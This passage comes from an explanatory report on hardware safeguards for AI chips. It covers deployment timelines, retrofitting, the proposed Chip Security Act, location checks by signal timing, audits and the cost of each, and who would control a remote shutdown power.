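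Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years has two parts. They guess that a manufacturer would need 1 to 4 years to add safeguards to all leading chip designs. They then use an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which suggests that a generation of chips stops being useful for leading AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor goes on sale. The estimate is the sum of the two ranges:

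$$(1 + 2.7)\ \text{to}\ (4 + 3.9) = 3.7\ \text{to}\ 7.9\ \text{years}$$

If a manufacturer began in January 2027, unprotected chips would lose their importance at the frontier between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites an earlier estimate with a slower best case, in which development takes 18 months to 4 years and deployment takes another 4 years.

The second part assumes that the world keeps buying computing power at an accelerating rate, so that new chips soon outnumber old ones. Petrie and Aarne note that the wait would be longer if this growth slowed. An agreement to limit AI development might slow it, which would keep the unprotected chips relevant for longer.

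Old chips also remain useful for work on less advanced models. Ansari stresses that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. A rule aimed at a fixed level of danger, rather than the most advanced models, would therefore have to cover older chips too.

Petrie and Aarne wanted safeguards ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might still be using the hardware in them after 2030. As an alternative to redesigning the chip, they propose retrofitting existing machines with a separately made guarantee processor and enclosure. This could avoid most of the chip designer's development time and the wait for old chips to become obsolete.

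Fitting the equipment would be a large but feasible job. Four million GPUs, at four to a tray, would fill a million trays. If each tray took an hour, 500 technicians each working 2,000 hours a year could finish in a year. Designing an enclosure that can handle the heat and resist tampering by a state would probably take longer.

Retrofitted parts depend heavily on the enclosure for protection, since they are easier to detach than circuits on the same silicon. Changing only the firmware would be even faster than retrofitting, and could make a chip require periodic authorisation. But the component's manufacturer normally has to sign the new firmware, and the device's existing physical weaknesses would remain.

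### The Chip Security Act

Existing law requires very little inspection or monitoring of AI chips. Ansari compared rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on companies to report their own computing, with no independent technical way to check the figures. American export controls restrict who may buy a chip, and officials then use trade data, intelligence, tips and some visits abroad to look for diverted chips.

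The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

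The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and its first example is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main alternatives as facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chips. One method is enough, and Rehman says the Commerce Department would choose it.

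Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a cheater could prepare for the visits, and that the one-year deadline is too long. The first objection seems right, although the department could still order unannounced visits. The second is harder to judge, because a year is short for developing hardware but long for installing software that NVIDIA already offers.

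The March text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", a phrase that may matter more. Companies would not have to invent anything, but this requirement would also do little to get enclosures or guarantee processors developed.

### In the defence bill, but not yet law

Congress took up the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

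A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. The requirements were close to becoming law but not yet in force. If the President signed the bill that month and negotiators had kept the March deadline, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to act.

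According to Faisal, the Act would have the department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, described the aim as tagging every chip that leaves the country so that officials can tell where it goes. Officials could track every exported chip this way and still not know whether its owner had altered it.

### Moved, altered or both

For a location signal, a trusted server times the chip's signed reply. The chip can be no farther away than

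$$d = \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

where $t$ is the time for the round trip and $v$ is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. The owner can make a chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster.

Location checks can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate that Voltgrid News attributes to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. That is easily accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which are more than 1,000 kilometres apart, but not to identify which building it is in, let alone which rack.

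The timing also can't expose an owner who runs the chip in China but has left a copy of its key in Malaysia. The table shows what each alternative in the Act would reveal in that case and in two simpler ones.

| Method | Moved but unaltered | Altered but not moved | Altered and moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | The chip is missing | Nothing, unless inspectors examine the hardware | The chip is missing, unless a substitute deceives the inspectors |
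| Company attestation | Nothing, if the company lies or doesn't know | The same | The same |
| Location signal | The reply is late or never comes | Usually nothing | Nothing, if the owner copied the key; otherwise a late or missing reply |

A company attestation is a statement by the firm, which is different from the signed report that a chip produces about its firmware. The company's attestation mainly gives prosecutors something to use later if the company lied. The Super Micro defendants allegedly staged thousands of replicas for auditors, so they would presumably have signed a false attestation too.

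Of the three, only an audit could find an altered chip still in its rack, and only if inspectors went beyond an inventory and opened some trays. The committee's text allows such an audit but doesn't require one. A location signal could also carry a report on the chip's firmware, which would reveal crude changes but not a hidden cable or a copied key.

### Can companies do it, and is it worth the money?

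The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account in November. According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, Foster recalled that NVIDIA's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but said that they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

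NVIDIA's announcement less than three weeks later makes Foster's account more believable, because a company that requires its overseas customers to run location software can hardly consider it infeasible. The association still has a point about testing. Nobody has published a large trial of location checks on chips whose owners are willing to open the machine and extract a key, which is different from checking chips whose owners cooperate.

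Some of the public evidence on costs comes from CSET, whose researchers compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers, reports that only physical inspections and location signals met all four tests. The other methods, including inventory software, fell short on security, which is a concern for a law that might accept inventory monitoring.

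The researchers then simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location signals did. The researchers recommend letting companies use either method at first. They see inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious signals.

The scale of smuggling makes a cheap method attractive. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as Fleet Intelligence covers. Even an imperfect check would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading it.

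But the simulations counted only diverted chips, so they left out the value of finding a changed circuit board or a false serial number during a visit. CSET's result is a good reason to use location signals against smuggling, though it doesn't show that they could replace inspections under an agreement about how owners use their chips.

### Who holds the switch?

Governments that buy American chips have reasons to object to safeguards under American control. The hardest objection to answer is that a foreign licence issuer could shut down their data centres. Ansari expects many states to find this power unacceptable, and notes that the IAEA cannot switch off a country's nuclear facilities.

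Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest sharing the power among a group of governments, so that all or most of them would have to approve certain actions. This would help, but either voting rule leaves a risk. If a chip needs regular licences and every government must approve them, any one government can shut down everyone's chips. A majority rule prevents that but lets a coalition shut down a rival's chips. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out what should happen when a government fails to answer.

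A simpler reply is to leave out the switch. Seals, cameras, network taps and location signals show what has happened but can't disable anything. An agreement that used only these couldn't stop a state that openly abandoned it. Many governments would find that limitation acceptable, and this may be the only version they would sign.

Secrecy is a more manageable problem because some methods reveal much less than others. A location signal reveals roughly where a chip is. Software that also collects data from the servers might reveal much more, and Faisal reports that Fleet Intelligence can track processors for US government audits. A foreign company could reasonably worry about sending that information to an American supplier. Ansari also relays a warning that oppressive governments could misuse chip registries. Designers can limit what information leaves the building, as in the guarded facility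 that releases only a verdict, but Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

In July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add all three American bills to the defence bill, China called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By early December, the two countries had announced no agreement that would let either inspect the other's AI chips. The Chip Security Act wouldn't create one, since it covers only US exports and gives China no right to examine anything in the United States.

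This kind of pressure may also reduce its own effectiveness. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls push a rival to develop its own chips faster, while lax ones encourage evasion. The United States can attach conditions to AI chips because few companies can make them. In 2023, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States were producing the most advanced kinds. The experts Ansari cites disagree about how long this will last. Some think China is years or decades from self-sufficiency, while others say Chinese chips are already approaching recent Western designs.

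Ansari concludes that the missing safeguards could take about as long to develop and deploy as this advantage will last. That is a serious problem for safeguards that the United States wants to impose as a condition of sale. It matters less for mutual inspection, which depends on consent and could cover Huawei's chips as well as NVIDIA's. If Chinese factories catch up before the safeguards are ready, the United States will have to negotiate for safeguards that it can now demand from buyers.
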